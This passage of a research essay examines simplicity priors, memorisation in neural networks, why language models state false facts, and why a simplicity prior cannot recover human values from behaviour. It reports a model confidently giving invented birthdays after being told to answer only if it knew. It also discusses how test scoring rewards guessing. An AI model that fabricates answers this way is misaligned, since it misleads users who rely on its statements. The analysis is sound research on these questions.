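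The second half of the proof works only if the network can run any program. Musat therefore assumes that the network applies the same layers repeatedly, for as long as needed, with a memory that can grow without limit. Most networks pass each input through a fixed number of layers. Musat notes that language models that write out intermediate steps can also run any program in principle, but Goldblum and colleagues point out that real ones can't because their context is limited. For networks without loops, Musat cites a 2025 result by Jacot that relates the size of the weights to the size of a circuit rather than the length of a program.

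The theorem describes the limit as K(f) goes to infinity, and convergence is slow. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights, but Musat's construction would use about 375,000 to store the program.

Musat also shows that weight decay can, in theory, select a nearly optimal two-part description of the training data, provided that the penalty has the right strength for the task and training finds the best possible weights. The theorem does not cover the weights that ordinary training reaches by gradient descent from a random starting point.

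Selecting the smallest network that fits is also different from using a simplicity prior. Suppose we gave each function a probability of 2^-N, where N is the number in Musat's formula. Each function with a complexity of a million bits would get a probability of about 2^-50,000, but there are about 2^1,000,000 such functions, so their probabilities would add up to far more than 1. This is an extreme case of a simplicity bias that is too weak to offset the number of complex functions. Random weights don't produce the universal prior here either. Musat proves that if we draw the weights of these looped networks independently and make the networks ever larger, either almost none of the networks have small weights or almost all of them never print anything.

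### Which kind of simplicity

Mingard and colleagues suggest that there may be useful links between their results and the optimality of Solomonoff's method. Sterkenburg is sceptical of this suggestion. Any predictor corresponds to a code that gives short descriptions to whatever the predictor makes probable, so we can describe any predictor as biased towards some kind of simplicity. This includes the chaotic network, whose most probable functions have short descriptions in a code built from its own probabilities. A match between a network and a Lempel–Ziv compressor identifies one particular bias, but Sterkenburg thinks we still need to find out for which data that bias is appropriate.

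The match is not trivial despite this objection, because Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published their algorithm in 1976 and nobody designed it to fit these networks. The 2018 work also tried other measures, including the number of operations in a short logical expression for the function, and Mingard and colleagues say that these give similar results.

But Sterkenburg is right that none of this justifies the universal prior. K has no settled value for a column of only 128 answers, because changing the universal computer can easily change it by more than 128 bits. The Boolean experiments therefore can't distinguish a bias towards low K from a bias towards strings that common compressors shorten.

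Longer output columns could distinguish a bias towards low K from a bias towards Lempel–Ziv compressibility. With twenty input bits, one possible function has the first 1,048,576 binary digits of pi as its outputs. Its K is small, but a Lempel–Ziv compressor would find almost nothing to shorten. A ten-layer network with random weights would presumably give this function no more probability than a patternless one, since ten layers are too few for the long calculation. If so, the network's bias is towards functions that are both regular and quick to compute, which is much narrower than Solomonoff's.

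### Underlying laws and local rules

This narrower bias affects what a network learns about the world. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, spend a limited amount of computation on each input, which rules out many short algorithms that would generalise well. They cite work from 2022 in which transformers learned shortcuts for problems with a recursive structure, and the shortcuts failed on new cases. These results are too old to measure what the systems of 2026 can do, but any learner that we judge only by its predictions can learn shortcuts like these.

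Suppose a network is trained on thousands of records like the first page of the student's notebook, where the ball has fallen about 4.9 centimetres after a tenth of a second, then 19.6, then 44.1. The network could predict the next distance by adding the gap between the last two readings to the last reading, then adding 9.8 centimetres, which gives 78.4. This rule works for every ball dropped near the Earth's surface, but it fails badly on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong. Someone who knew the law of fall could work out the new value of g from a few readings.

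If all the records come from the Earth, the law and the local rule have the same log loss, and the law is at least as long as the local rule. A simplicity prior therefore doesn't favour the law. Adding records from the Moon and Mars would change this, because a separate rule for each place takes more bits than one law with an adjustable g. More records from the Earth wouldn't show which of the two a network has learned, so we would have to test it under a gravity that was missing from its training data.

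In other cases, the simplest rule that fits is a bad one. If all the pictures of sea bass come from murky water, "the water is murky" is a shorter rule than any description of the fish. The learning bound doesn't help, since it covers only new pictures from the same source. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* therefore recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that people have struggled with for decades. One of its methods is to train a deliberately weak network first. If the weak network does well on a hard problem, the data probably contain a shortcut.

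This advice is compatible with a simplicity prior over explanations of all the data, including pictures from clear water that nobody has taken yet. It conflicts only with trusting the shortest rule that fits the existing pictures. But to apply it, someone has to know beforehand that recognising fish is hard, which is the kind of background fact Norton had in mind.

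## Facts that a learning system has to memorise

Some questions have answers that no rule predicts. Suppose a language model has to complete "Mia's birthday is ...", where Mia is a stranger and the text contains no clue to the date. If we ignore 29 February, the best forecast gives each date a probability of 1/365, for a loss of log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. Seeing other people's birthdays doesn't reduce this loss. The model can store Mia's birthday if it appeared in the training data, look it up somewhere, or remain uncertain.

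### Networks that fit random labels

Networks easily store arbitrary facts. Zhang and colleagues showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) with CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They replaced the label of every training picture with a random one and left the training settings unchanged. The networks still learned all the labels. On new pictures they were wrong 90 per cent of the time, no better than random guessing. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training pictures, so the networks had stored about 166,000 bits of noise.

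*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why networks' ability to fit random labels is a problem for statistical learning theory. If the set of rules a network can learn were simple, the network's training error would be close to its true error. With random labels the true error has to be high, so the training error would be high too, but it was almost zero. The set is therefore not simple, yet the same networks predict well when the labels are real.

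The result is less of a problem for a simplicity prior, which ranks hypotheses without excluding any. A fairly short hypothesis fits the real labels, but only long hypotheses that contain the labels themselves fit random ones. Networks' bias towards simple functions may work in much the same way.

### Why rare cases have to be memorised

Storing random labels doesn't help with prediction, but a learner can't always tell which labels are useless. Feldman (2019) builds on this in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treating the pictures in a category as a mixture of many small groups, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. The learner can't reliably guess a group's label until it has seen a member. A few groups are common and a great many are rare, so a training set will contain many pictures that are the only ones from their group.

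Remembering a picture's label noticeably improves predictions if the picture comes from a group that makes up about one in n of all pictures, where n is the size of the training set. The label is almost useless if the group is so rare that it will hardly ever come up again. The learner can't tell from a single picture which kind of group it came from, so it has to memorise labels from both kinds to avoid missing the useful ones.

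Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples, and the frequency of the i-th most common group is proportional to 1/i. About 17 per cent of the examples are the only ones from their group. On average, each of these groups accounts for about 0.47/50,000 of future cases, five times the frequency of the rarest group. A learner that does not memorise these 8,500 examples therefore has to guess on about 8 per cent of future cases. With ten equally common categories, a tenth of the guesses will be right, so the extra error is about 7 percentage points. Even the best possible learner has an error of about 15 per cent, because some groups never appear in training.

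The argument also applies to labels that might be wrong. If the learner has no other examples to go by, it should memorise the observed label as long as that label is still the most probable one. If the example belongs to a group with many other members, the learner can infer the right label from them and should ignore a label that differs from theirs.

In a later study, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang looked for memorised examples in standard image sets. They counted an example as memorised if networks labelled it correctly after training on it but usually not after training without it. The memorised examples were a mix of mislabelled pictures, outliers and unusual but correctly labelled pictures. Removing them from the training data made the networks significantly less accurate on new pictures.

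Feldman also cites differential privacy, a family of training methods that limit how much any one example can affect the result. Private training reached 82.7 per cent accuracy on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8 per cent for the same models trained without privacy. Private methods add noise, which could explain some of the gap. But the mistakes were mainly on unusual pictures, and other work found larger losses in accuracy for groups with few examples, as Feldman's theory predicts.

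The theory assumes that the common cases don't reveal the labels of the rare ones. If a short rule covers both, the learner doesn't need to memorise. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear how far the proofs that memorisation is necessary apply to more typical data sets, and adds that memorising wrong labels can hurt when there are many of them. By contrast, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that learners can combine memorised rare cases to handle new ones.

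### How many facts fit in a network

Storage is limited. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the limit in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small language models on random strings. Each string had 64 symbols, drawn independently from an alphabet of 2,048, so each symbol carried 11 bits and each string carried 704. No rule predicts such strings, so if a trained model encodes them in fewer than 704 bits each, the difference is information it has stored about them.

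As the team added strings, the amount stored rose and then levelled off. The level was roughly proportional to the number of parameters (a network's weights), averaging 3.51 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 strings. These weights took 16 bits each, and doubling their precision to 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83. All these figures are lower bounds, since better training might have stored more.

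At 3.5 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could hold about 410 million birthdays if it stored nothing else. Storing the birthdays of all eight billion people would take about 20 billion parameters. These figures cover only the dates and assume that every question is about someone whose birthday is stored. To answer "I don't know" for 99 per cent of the people whose birthdays are not stored, the model would need at least log₂ 100, or about 6.6, further bits per stored person, which would reduce the 410 million to about 230 million.

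Other experiments give lower figures. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports 2.9 bits per parameter for a small trained network that linked random pairs of numbers to a third number. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds about 0.8 bits per parameter for networks trained on random labels. At that rate, the 410 million birthdays would fall to about 95 million. The capacity evidently depends on the kind of fact and on the training.

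Repetition is another reason for caution. Morris and colleagues trained each model on about two billion strings, counting repeats, so a model with 36,000 strings to learn was trained on each one more than 50,000 times. Many facts in ordinary text appear only a few times. The figures measure how much a network can hold, which may be far more than it learns from one reading.

Large language models are also trained on much more text than they can store. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). At 3.5 bits per parameter, it could store only about one bit for every 500 tokens. The models they trained on text memorised individual passages until their storage was full. When trained on more text than that, the models stored less about each passage and began to predict new text better.

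### Errors about facts that no rule predicts

Even with unlimited storage, a network can't learn a birthday that never appeared in its training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training will lead it to give a date anyway. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none in the right season.

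The proof uses a simple model of arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list of equally probable answers and independently of all other questions. Each of the N training examples pairs a question with either the correct answer or "I don't know". The training data contain no mistakes, there is only one way to write each answer, and each question is as likely to appear after training as it was during training.

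The singleton rate is the share of the N examples whose question receives an answer exactly once in the training data. With a probability of at least 99 per cent, the trained model satisfies

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where w is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays) and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

The singleton rate comes from Alan Turing, who showed that the probability that the next item will be new can be estimated well by the share of items seen exactly once in a sample. If a fifth of the examples give the birthday of someone who appears only once, then about a fifth of further examples would concern someone who has not appeared before. The model may remember every birthday it has seen, but it can only guess the birthdays of these new people. If it states dates as often as the training text does, nearly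 all of these guesses will be false.

The term δ makes this last step exact. For the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/w, δ is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the distribution that produced the training data. If the two totals differ, scaling the model's probabilities for these answers up or down would reduce its log loss. Since training minimises log loss, it should make δ small.

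With a singleton rate of 20 per cent and perfect calibration, the formula guarantees an error rate of at least about 8 per cent for a million examples and 18 per cent for a hundred million. The guarantee can't be much stronger, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is hardly above the singleton rate.

The model's best possible forecast for a stranger's birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365. The false statement arises when the software picks one of those dates at random and prints it as an answer.

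The result depends on assumptions that real data don't fully meet. Many facts are partly predictable (a person's name can hint at their nationality or generation, for example), and this lowers the error rate. Mistakes in the training data and several ways of writing each fact would probably raise it. An earlier version of the theorem, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), gives no statistical reason for errors about facts that tend to appear more than once, such as references to books and articles. Language models were notorious for inventing such references, so the theorem explains only some of their errors.

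It also does not apply to every system. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program makes no errors if it answers from a database and a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". Such a program is badly calibrated in the sense of δ, because it does not imitate its training text. Developers can therefore reduce these errors by training a model further after it has learned to predict text.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are scored for the errors that remain. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so even guessing a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, improves the expected score. They propose that test instructions state a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one, guessing improves the expected score only above 90 per cent confidence. This would remove the incentive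 for such guesses, but they don't test whether it makes models more reliable.

### Epiplexity

Some data, such as a stranger's birthday, are unpredictable because the learner lacks the information, and others because the calculation would take too long. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate what a learner with limited computation can learn from what will look random to it.

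Fix a time limit T, and consider every program that can, within that limit, calculate the probability of any possible data set and generate random data with those probabilities. Let P* be the program that gives the shortest two-part description of the data on average. Then

epiplexity = the length of P*

time-bounded entropy = the expected log loss of P*

For a million fair coin tosses, P* is very short and its log loss is a million bits, so the epiplexity is low and the entropy is high. For a million zeros, both are low. Epiplexity is high only if a long program predicts the data better than shorter ones do, by enough to offset its extra length.

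The time limit matters for data such as the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random key into a long sequence. If the key has 256 bits and the sequence has a million, K is at most a little more than the combined length of the key and the generator. But if the generator is secure, no practical method can tell the sequence from coin tosses without the key, so any practical learner has to treat this highly compressible sequence as noise. Finzi and colleagues prove that such sequences have almost maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Their proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers widely believe but nobody has proved.

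They also trained networks on rows of black and white cells that change colour by a fixed rule. The networks had to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the networks soon predicted perfectly, so both quantities were low. Under rule 30, Stephen Wolfram's example of irregular detail with a simple cause, the networks made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more computation, and epiplexity was high.

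Any of these rules takes only eight bits to specify, so the networks trained on rule 54 learned far more than the rule. A small network doesn't have enough computation to run the rule for 48 steps, so it has to learn how recurring patterns move and collide. In a related experiment, the epiplexity rose with the computing budget and then dropped abruptly, probably because the networks then had enough computation to apply the rule step by step. At smaller budgets, a preference for the shortest program would have favoured one that the learner couldn't run in time.

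Most of the information in real data was random. Finzi and colleagues compared web text, chess games and small photographs. Text had the most epiplexity and photographs had the least. More than 99 per cent of the information in the photographs was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values. These figures are estimates, because nobody can search through all programs. A quick method based on the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss typically gives values several times larger than a more careful method does, but the two mostly rank data sets in the same order.

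A learner can reach high epiplexity by memorising facts rather than finding general rules. Suppose a hundred documents mention the same birthday, and a program has to predict each document separately. Guessing the date each time takes about 850 bits in total, while storing it once takes 8.5 bits plus whatever identifies the person. P* will therefore contain the date, which counts as structure even though no rule predicts it. Finzi and colleagues warn that epiplexity measures how much a learner extracts, whether or not it is useful for a particular task.

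### What a preference for simplicity costs

The birthday example also gives a rough idea of how strong a preference for simplicity should be. Suppose a network needs 8.5 bits to store a date and 20 more to link it to the right person. Storing the birthday lowers the log loss by 8.5 bits each time it appears in the training data. If the learner counts a bit of description the same as a bit of loss, storing the birthday is worthwhile once it appears at least four times.

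If the network counts a bit of description ten times as heavily, storing a date is worthwhile only from the 34th mention, so it discards true birthdays that it has seen thirty times. At a tenth of the weight, it stores every date at the first mention, including misprints. No setting perfectly separates true dates from misprints, because they can look the same after one mention.

By Feldman's argument, a learner that uses equal weights probably stores too little, because those weights reflect only the savings on the training data, and a fact that appeared there once may be needed again. How much a learner should store therefore depends on which questions it will face, which can't be determined from the length of a description.

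A simplicity prior doesn't have this drawback if the learner keeps all its data. The hypothesis "everyone has one fixed birthday, and all dates are equally probable" is short. It loses 8.5 bits when Mia's birthday first comes up and nothing when it comes up again, because the forecast then uses the earlier record. Her birthday stays in the data, so the hypothesis doesn't have to contain it. A network that keeps only its weights after training doesn't have that record.

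A learner with access to search or a database can look up facts that its weights don't store. If x is Mia's birthday and y is the database, the conditional complexity K(x given y) is almost zero bits for a learner that can look up her name. The weights then need to hold only the rules for finding and reading entries. A strong preference for simplicity does much less harm here, because a birthday removed from the weights is still in the database.

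Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced false statements, but they warn that a model still has an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing. The database may also contain misprints. Looking something up also requires a key, such as a person's name when the fact is a birthday. A photograph of an unusual bird has no such key, so the learner has to find the most similar stored pictures, and it must already have learned which similarities matter.

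## Inferring human values with a simplicity prior

Knowing some human values may not let anyone work out the rest, just as knowing some people's birthdays doesn't reveal other people's. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argues in *Complexity of value* (2016) that if programmers had to write down everything an AI should aim for, and the AI could never look at people again to learn more, the program would need a large amount of data. He holds that any goal short enough to fit on a page of code would lead the AI to do the wrong things.

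He starts from a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. When we consider small changes, some of these seem to be only means to others. For example, a little more freedom usually makes people happier. But an AI that could bring about any outcome, and aimed only at happiness, would not need freedom to achieve it. It would make many brains and set each one to maximum happiness.

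Yudkowsky also appeals to the counting argument. Fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes, so he expects that attempts to reduce values to a short principle will fail. (The fraction is actually below 2^-79, because ten bytes are 80 bits.) This is weak evidence, because the counting argument concerns strings chosen at random, and human values came from evolution and culture. The failure of actual attempts, such as Jeremy Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure, is stronger evidence. Still, people might discard some of their apparent values after enough thought. For example, someone might decide that their tendency to get bored is just a habit and not worth preserving.

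Another claim is that values are fragile. An AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of a good life might achieve none of the value rather than 95 per cent, because the missing 50 bytes might contain the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy the result. If so, the number of missing bytes is a poor guide to the harm.

Yudkowsky thinks learning facts has a simple core, which is to prefer simple hypotheses that match the evidence. Evolution selected people for finding fruit and avoiding snakes, but their descendants could work out general relativity. He sees no such core in ethics, so an AI that behaves well on three kinds of moral problem may fail on a fourth.

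### Complex values and complex outcomes

In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, Wei Dai distinguishes the complexity of values from the complexity of the outcomes they lead to. Suppose a man has all the values of an ordinary person, plus a much stronger desire to fill the universe with matter that does nothing but feel pleasure. As long as he can't act on this desire, he lives like anyone else. A sufficiently powerful AI with his values would make the universe nearly uniform, even though those values are at least as complex as ours.

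Simple values can also have complicated-looking results. The goal of winning at Go takes few bits to state, but people have written very elaborate programs to achieve it. In the sense of Kolmogorov complexity, the best outcome for a simple goal can't be much more complex than the list of options. A program with unlimited time could go through the list, score each outcome and print the first one with the highest score, so

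K(best outcome) ≤ K(values) + K(list of possible outcomes) + a constant

Complicated behaviour is not evidence of complicated values, because the complexity can come from the environment. A commuter's route through a city may take hundreds of bits to describe, but most of those bits come from the street map, and the commuter may only want to get home quickly.

### What remains to specify once behaviour is known

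Yudkowsky's claim is about an AI that has to be complete without further observation. For an AI that can watch people, the relevant quantity is the conditional complexity, K(values given behaviour). This could be much smaller than K(values), just as the outline of Iceland takes few bits to describe to someone who has a map.

Suppose human values take 8,000 bits to describe without any other data, but a 50-bit program can extract them from a full record of human behaviour. The programmers then have to supply only 50 bits, but there are about 10^15 strings of that length, and many of the programs among them would extract something else from the same record, such as the total number of cigarettes smoked. A low conditional complexity means that a suitable short program exists, but it doesn't help anyone identify that program.

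Even K(values) on its own might be small if computation were unlimited. Yudkowsky mentions a possible machine of about 100 states that re-runs evolution, discarding a hundred billion intelligent species before it finds one similar to humanity. He excludes such methods because they would need unrealistic amounts of computing power and would create and destroy vast numbers of minds. They would also need a rule for inferring the simulated people's values.

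### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning means trying to infer what people want from what they do. Most methods assume that people act optimally, apart from random slips. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong examine what a learner can infer if it replaces this assumption with a simplicity prior.

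They describe a person with three functions. The policy gives the action the person takes in each situation. The reward function gives each possible action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person wants it. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all of the person's reasoning, forgetfulness and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's behaviour if

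planner(reward) = policy

Mindermann and Armstrong assume the learner is given the person's whole policy from the start. It can predict what the person would do in every situation, so observing them for longer would give it no new information.

Suppose a smoker named Anna says she wants to quit. She lights a cigarette with her coffee on 19 mornings out of 20, and she has twice bought nicotine patches. Most people would say that she values her health and independence but often gives in to cravings. In this framework, health and independence belong to the reward, and the cravings belong to the planner. Anna's statement doesn't settle what she values, because talking is also behaviour. Any planner-reward pair compatible with her behaviour has to account for the statement, but it doesn't have to make the statement true.

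*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* gives a simpler case, in which an agent keeps pressing one button until an outside observer presses a switch, then presses a second button instead. The switch might have forced the agent to act against its wishes, freed it to act on them, or changed them. Similarly, nicotine might have overridden Anna's wishes or given her a new one.

### Three explanations that fit any behaviour

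For any policy and any reward function at all, some planner connects them, because a planner can ignore the reward and simply return the policy. Mindermann and Armstrong single out three pairs that are easy to construct for any person. Applied to Anna, they are:

- A fixed planner with no reward. Anna wants nothing, and her planner returns her actual policy whatever reward it receives. An AI that tried to satisfy her wants would have no reason to do one thing rather than another.
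- A perfect planner that rewards whatever she does. Each action she takes has a reward of 1 and every alternative has 0. She wants to light the cigarette, and a minute later she wants to say that she would like to quit. An AI would help her to go on doing both.
- A perfectly perverse planner with that reward reversed. Each action she takes has a reward of −1, every alternative has 0, and she always picks the lowest. An AI would try to stop her from smoking, but also from eating breakfast and phoning her sister.

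Nobody would accept these three explanations, but a simplicity prior doesn't rule them out, because their description lengths are all close to the minimum.

Any compatible pair provides a way of computing the policy, which is to apply the planner to the reward. This takes only a short instruction, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. In the other direction, a short instruction turns the policy into any of the three pairs. For the perfect planner, for example, the program needs a loop that finds the action with the highest reward and a rule that gives 1 to whatever the policy recommends. Therefore

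K(policy) ≤ K(any compatible pair) + a

K(each of the three pairs) ≤ K(policy) + b

where a and b are the lengths of the instructions. If Anna's policy takes a million bits and each instruction takes 25, the three pairs are at most 50 bits longer than the shortest compatible pair.

The proof requires a language in which these instructions are short. Mindermann and Armstrong call a language c-reasonable if none of the conversions adds more than c bits. Without this condition the result can fail, because a contrived language could make the right pair the shortest.

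### Reversing both parts of the right explanation

A second result concerns the explanation most people would give, which pairs the correct planner with the correct reward. We can negate the reward and change the planner so that it maps each reward to the policy the original planner produced for the negative of that reward. The two changes cancel, so the policy stays the same.

Under the reversed explanation, Anna wants illness and dependence but is bad at getting them. She keeps buying patches because she is failing at these goals, and she succeeds when she has cravings. An AI that acted on this explanation would bring her cigarettes.

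Reversing a pair twice restores it, so either pair can be described as the other with extra minus signs. Those signs therefore don't settle which pair is simpler, although even ten additional bits would count heavily against the longer one. A table of benefits with the instruction "pick the highest" takes about as many bits as a table of harms with the instruction "pick the lowest". The choice of language determines which is slightly shorter, and that choice has no connection to what Anna wants.

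A short calculation, which is not theirs, shows how this affects decisions. If the original and reversed pairs have equal weight, their rewards average to zero for every outcome. The pairs with the perfect and perverse planners cancel in the same way, and the pair with no reward contributes nothing. An AI that maximised the average would be indifferent between helping Anna to quit and helping her to smoke. If the language happened to make the original or reversed pair ten bits shorter than the other, the AI would be almost certain about the sign of her values, for no good reason.

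Caution doesn't remove the risk either. Suppose Anna's possible futures range from −10 to 10 on the correct reward, and an AI chooses a plan that scores 4, which is 6 short of the best. On the reversed reward, the same plan scores −4, which is 14 short. The two shortfalls add up to 20 for any plan, so at least one is 10 or more. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that whatever an agent does, it falls short on some reward function by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Mindermann and Armstrong apply this to value inference, because behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function.

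### Whether the sensible explanation is longer

The results so far are compatible with a simplicity prior working quite well. If the sensible pair were the shortest, and the three strange pairs were each 50 bits longer, the prior would make each strange pair about 10^15 times less probable than the sensible one. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably longer than the minimum. They can't state the conjecture precisely, because a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably itself solve the problem of inferring values.

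Their case for it begins with how detailed human biases are. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of Anna's planner has to specify how much each such bias shifts each of her choices. The three strange pairs have no such detail, since the perfect planner never makes a mistake and the perverse planner always makes the same one.

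They add that judgements of irrationality depend on who makes them. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In experiments by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of survey questions affects what people say they value. A particular sensible pair would therefore contain information that Anna's behaviour doesn't provide, about the person who judged the pair sensible. Finally, philosophers and economists have long tried and failed to find a simple rule for inferring values from behaviour.

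These arguments are weaker than the proofs. The detail in Anna's biases makes the sensible pair long, but her policy is long too, and only the difference between their lengths matters. If the brain that produces her policy has separate parts for wanting and for planning, the sensible pair might be the shortest program for that policy. The strange pairs have to generate the policy first, so they would then contain the sensible pair and be slightly longer. The search may be long, but physicists haven't found a complete set of laws either, and few people conclude that simplicity can't guide them.

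A standard identity makes the disagreement clearer. Because the pair determines the policy, up to a constant

K(pair) = K(policy) + K(pair given the shortest program for the policy)

The last term is the extra length of the sensible pair. The conjecture is therefore nearly equivalent to saying that Anna's values and failings remain complex for someone who knows everything about her behaviour. If the sensible pair's extra length is 500 bits and each strange pair's is 50, the sensible pair starts out about 10^135 times less probable than each strange pair.

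The conjecture seems more likely to be true than false. There was no evolutionary pressure for brains to separate wants cleanly from errors, and people disagree about where the division lies, which suggests that behaviour doesn't determine it. But even if the conjecture is false, the proved results show that the reversed pair is about as short as the sensible one, so a simplicity prior can't reliably distinguish what Anna wants from its opposite.

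### Why physics doesn't have the same problem

A preference for simplicity serves physicists well, though the argument might seem to imply that it shouldn't. In physics, laws applied to a starting state produce a history, much as a planner applied to a reward produces a policy. One could propose an empty starting state with a "law" that lists every event, or a starting state that contains the whole history with a law that does nothing. By the same reasoning, both descriptions are close to the minimum length.

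It serves them well for prediction, which, as with the bent coin, doesn't depend on where the boundary between the two parts of the description lies. But someone who wants to know what Anna values has to know where that boundary is. All compatible pairs predict the same behaviour and have the same log loss, so dominance doesn't help to choose between them. An AI could correctly predict every cigarette Anna smokes and still be wrong about whether she wants to quit.

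*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes a similar distinction. We often treat people as having intentions because this helps us predict them, but we ask about their preferences in order to satisfy them, so the best description of a person for one purpose may be useless for the other.

The comparison with physics isn't perfect, because physicists also ask what would have happened from a different starting state. They can't work this out from a law that merely lists events, so they too need the right division between laws and starting states. But they can set up many different starting states and see what happens, while a learner that already knows Anna's whole policy has no further experiment of this kind to try.

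*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) proposes an explanation of human behaviour with no reward, in which people complete patterns they have learned from the society around them. On this account, Anna smokes with her coffee because that is her routine, and says she wants to quit because that is what smokers say. Theories of rational choice have to assume a mechanism that maximises utility and a utility function for every context. The new theory assumes neither, so the paper argues that Occam's razor should favour it.

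A theory with fewer assumptions does not necessarily have a shorter description, however. This theory must also describe the norms that Anna has learned, which could take as many bits as a utility function. Even if it predicts her better, that doesn't show that she wants nothing. An AI might have to work out what is appropriate to do for her instead of what maximises her reward, and that is not obviously easier.

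### Assumptions about how people make mistakes

People do form views about what others want, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would let an AI infer human values.

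One candidate assumption is that people usually try to get what they want. It excludes the perverse planner and probably the reversed Anna, but not the perfect planner, under which Anna wants every cigarette she smokes. Adding the assumption that people sometimes make mistakes excludes the perfect planner, but a pair in which Anna makes one mistake a year would satisfy both assumptions. Each additional rule leaves other strange pairs, and someone who kept adding rules would end up describing the sensible pair by hand.

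Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes noisy rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Anna smokes on 19 mornings out of 20, so the model infers that she values smoking ln 19, or about 2.9 units, more than not smoking. If she cut down to 15 mornings out of 20, the difference would fall to about 1.1, but the model would still infer that she prefers to smoke. Because the model allows only for random mistakes, it treats a mistake she makes nearly every day as a preference, and more data only make the estimate more precise.

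Even when noisy rationality is true, a person's choices don't fully determine their reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar's result that we can infer the reward only up to a term that depends on the person's situation, assuming we know how actions affect the world and how much the person discounts the future. The term works like a loan. Suppose Anna receives a bonus when she becomes a non-smoker, pays interest on it for as long as she remains one, and repays it if she starts again. The loan is worth nothing overall, so it doesn't affect her choices, and we can't tell from them whether it is part of her reward.

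*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a person's beliefs as another unknown. Anna might smoke because she enjoys it, because she cares little about the distant future, or because she underestimates the danger. Economists often assume that beliefs match the true probabilities, which helps to identify the reward but rules out the last explanation without testing it. Experiments that change a person's circumstances, such as raising the price of cigarettes, can help. Also, all the rewards that fit a person's choices give the same predictions for some new circumstances. But these methods still need a planner, and Mindermann and Armstrong's learner is already given Anna's response to every change in price, so such experiments would give it no new information.

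Other researchers model specific human limitations. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes irrational behaviour to imperfect memory and infers the details of a person's memory from what they do. If Anna smokes because she has forgotten how bad she felt after her last relapse, such a model could count that as an error. According to the paper's conclusion, the method assumes that both the person and the AI know how the environment works, and its memory model is probably too simple for real people.

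Anna may also be learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for handling human errors assumed that a person's policy stays fixed. If she tries willpower, then patches, then avoiding the café, her early failures may show only that she didn't yet know what worked. A method that allows for learning could give more weight to her later choices. It assumes less than noisy rationality does, but it still assumes that the changes in her behaviour are progress towards something she wants. If she gave up trying to quit, the same reasoning might suggest that she had learned how much she likes smoking.

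### Known rewards and human feedback

Another way to separate wants from errors is to observe people when we already know what they want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which accepts Mindermann and Armstrong's conclusion about simplicity, proposes recording people's behaviour on tasks whose rewards are known or can be labelled, then training a learner to infer rewards directly from behaviour. For example, researchers could pay smokers a large sum for each day without a cigarette and see how often they fail. If people who clearly want the money still smoke on many days, the learner has evidence that frequent smoking is compatible with a strong wish to stop.

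This supplies information that Anna's own behaviour lacks, but it works only if she makes the same kinds of mistakes as the people in the labelled tasks. Someone also has to supply the labels by deciding that the smokers wanted the money more than the cigarettes. That is a normative assumption, though a fairly safe one if the sum is large enough.

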